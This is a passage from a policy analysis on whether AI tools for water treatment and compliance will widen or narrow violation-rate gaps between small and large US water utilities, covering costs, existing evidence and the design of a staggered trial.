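gap = 6.5 × (1 − *ae*) − 4 × (1 − *AE*)

The gap in violation rates shrinks only if the share of violations a tool prevents across all small utilities is more than about 62 percent of the share it prevents across all large ones. For example, if a tool prevents 20 percent of violations at the utilities that use it, and half of large utilities but only 5 percent of small ones adopt it, the rate for large utilities falls from 4 to 3.6 percent and the rate for small ones falls from 6.5 to about 6.4 percent. The gap then grows from 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.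 At least 31 percent of small utilities would have to adopt the tool to keep the gap from growing.

If the gap widened in this way, small towns would still have slightly better water than before, but larger places would have improved faster. It would be worse if the tool caused violations at small utilities because nobody there had time to check it. In that case *e* would be negative, and the missed samples described above could hide the violations.

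Cost is the main reason to expect lower adoption by small utilities. Suppose a dosing tool costs $30,000 a year, whatever the size of the plant. That is $150 a connection for a village with 200 connections and $0.60 for a city with 50,000. The same money would pay for 750 hours of an operator's time at $40 an hour, or more than 14 hours a week. A village operator may spend less than that on treatment in total, in which case the tool could not pay for itself by saving labour.

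Charging by number of connections would help the village but make it a less attractive customer. At $2 a connection, the city would pay $100,000 a year and the village $400. One technician visit could cost the vendor more than the village pays in a year, so a sensible vendor would sell to the city first and offer the village little support. This is consistent with the few large utilities that had tried AI by the time of Rapp and colleagues' survey, and with the lack of measured results from small ones.

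Small utilities also have less data to fit a model to and less money for the equipment the tool depends on, so it may work less well for them even at the same price. A village that spends $30,000 on software cannot spend it on a better chlorine analyser or a new pump, which might prevent more violations.

### Why the gap could narrow

The best argument that the tools narrow the gap is that utilities with the least help have the most to gain from basic help. In a city with a compliance officer, who already tracks sampling dates and writes public notices, an office assistant would save the officer time but prevent few violations. At a utility where one operator does everything, the same assistant could keep the operator from forgetting to send a notice. In the formula, *e* could be much larger than *E*.

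Small utilities can also afford office software. Bonawandt gives a price of $30 a month for Microsoft's Copilot, so one subscription costs $360 a year, or $1.80 a connection in the village. It would pay for itself if it saved nine hours of work a year.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But computing may be a small part of what a dosing tool costs. Suppose it accounts for $3,000 of the $30,000 fee, and sensors, installation, support and checking account for the rest. A 13-fold fall would cut the computing cost to about $230 and the total to about $27,200. Even if the vendor passed on the whole saving, the village would still pay $136 a connection.

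Falling prices therefore help most with software that needs no equipment at the plant. Most of that software deals with reports, notices and questions, where small utilities have the highest violation rates. Cheap office tools seem likely to narrow the monitoring and reporting gap somewhat if small utilities adopt them. Dosing tools are more likely to widen the health-based gap for the next few years, because larger utilities can afford them and have the staff to check them. For arsenic and nitrate, the tools will probably make little difference to either group.

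A shared service could change this. If 100 villages of 200 connections split one $30,000 contract, each would pay $300 a year, or $1.50 a connection. Each village would still need its own sensors and someone to test its water, but the price of the software would no longer be the obstacle.

### What has anyone measured?

No published study with a comparison group appears to have measured compliance at small utilities before and after they adopted a machine-learning tool. The closest is Fontus Blue's own case study of one city, Campbell, Ohio. The acceptance rates at the larger plants that Jacobs described do not show whether violations fell.

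Evidence on simpler kinds of help is also thin. Congress asked EPA whether utilities with asset management plans comply better, but EPA could not answer because its national database does not record which utilities have such plans. Most of the state policies that encourage or require the plans were also too recent to have measurable effects. Likewise, unless states start recording which utilities use which machine-learning tools, and since when, nobody will be able to compare those utilities' compliance with that of others.

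EPA's compliance advisers, who give struggling systems tailored help, had assisted 336 drinking water systems by the end of fiscal 2025. Over the five years to September 2025, EPA also "addressed" 49 percent of the systems on its list of top violators through technical assistance and enforcement. Because that work combined advice with enforcement, the figures don't show how much the advice achieved by itself.

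A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because many violators recover anyway. About 16 percent of community water systems had at least one health-based violation between 2017 and 2021. About 10 percent of all systems had a violation but were back in compliance by the end of that period, while about 1 percent were in violation throughout. If a vendor had installed a tool at every system that had a violation, most would have improved even if the tool had no effect, and the vendor could have claimed the credit.

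Weather could distort a trial's results in the same way. If the first year was wet and the second was dry, turbidity violations would probably fall with or without the tool. Lim's method avoids some of this distortion by comparing each system with itself over time and accounting for the season, and a trial could do the same.

### A study that would settle it

The fairest study design would stagger adoption. Suppose 300 small utilities agree to take part. The researchers sort them into sets of three, matched on size, water source, ownership, state and past violations. They draw lots within each set to decide which utility gets the tool in the first year, the second and the third. During the first two years, the utilities still waiting serve as the comparison group. Drawing lots matters because a utility that volunteers to go first is probably better run than one that puts it off. Every utility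 eventually gets the tool, which should make recruitment easier.

An outside contractor should collect the same samples at every utility, as the one in Texas does for chemicals. Otherwise a tool that improves sampling would appear to cause breaches, as in the example of the reminders. The samples should be tested for byproducts, bacteria, and chlorine at the far end of the pipes, so that the researchers would notice if a tool reduced byproducts by adding too little chlorine.

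The researchers should count breaches of contaminant limits, treatment failures, missed samples, late reports and missing notices separately, and keep missed lead inventories apart from other treatment violations. A single total would be nearly useless, since clearing fifty old notices could outweigh a new breach of the arsenic limit. Nitrate would be a useful test of the study, because a chlorine tool should not affect it. If nitrate also fell at the utilities with the tool, something else differed between the groups.

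Such a study would have to be large, because health-based violations are fairly rare. The table assumes a simple comparison of utilities with and without the tool, and shows how many each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | Utilities in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Any health-based violation in a year | A fall from 6.5% to 4.3% | About 1,700 |
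| Any monitoring or reporting violation in a year | A fall from 33% to 22% | About 250 |
| Average trihalomethane level | A fall of 8 micrograms per litre | About 100 |

*Calculated at the usual 5 percent significance level. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 20 micrograms per litre between utilities.*

A trial that measures contaminant concentrations needs far fewer utilities than one that counts violations, because concentrations reflect small improvements, while a violation record changes only when a utility crosses the limit. A trial with 300 utilities could therefore provide useful evidence about trihalomethanes, but probably not about health-based violations as a whole. The eight or more trials that the Water Research Foundation plans for generative AI are too few for any of these outcomes.

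Researchers can also use existing readings, though gathering them is laborious. *Environmental justice and drinking water quality* (Schaider, Swetschinski and colleagues, 2019) analysed nitrate levels at 39,466 community water systems, but the data had to come from individual states because no national database existed. The study found that 5.6 million people had water averaging at least half the nitrate limit. Most violation records would not show a change at that level. A 2024 rule requires states to send EPA their monitoring data every year, which should make later studies easier.

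The trial should follow each utility for more than a year after it adopts the tool, because compliance with the trihalomethane limit of 80 micrograms per litre depends on the average of the last four quarters. If a utility has had readings of 100 and the tool immediately brings them down to 70, the average falls to 92.5 in the first quarter, 85 in the second and 77.5 in the third. The utility would stay in violation for the first two quarters even though its new readings were below the limit.

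To learn how the tool affects the gap, the researchers would need to repeat the trial at larger utilities and find out how many utilities of each size buy the tool when nobody is paying them to. They should also count utilities that stop using it, since a small utility may abandon a working tool when the only person who understood it leaves. One group of small utilities should get a printed sampling calendar and a monthly phone call instead of software. If that group misses as few samples as the others, states could afford to offer the same help to every small utility.
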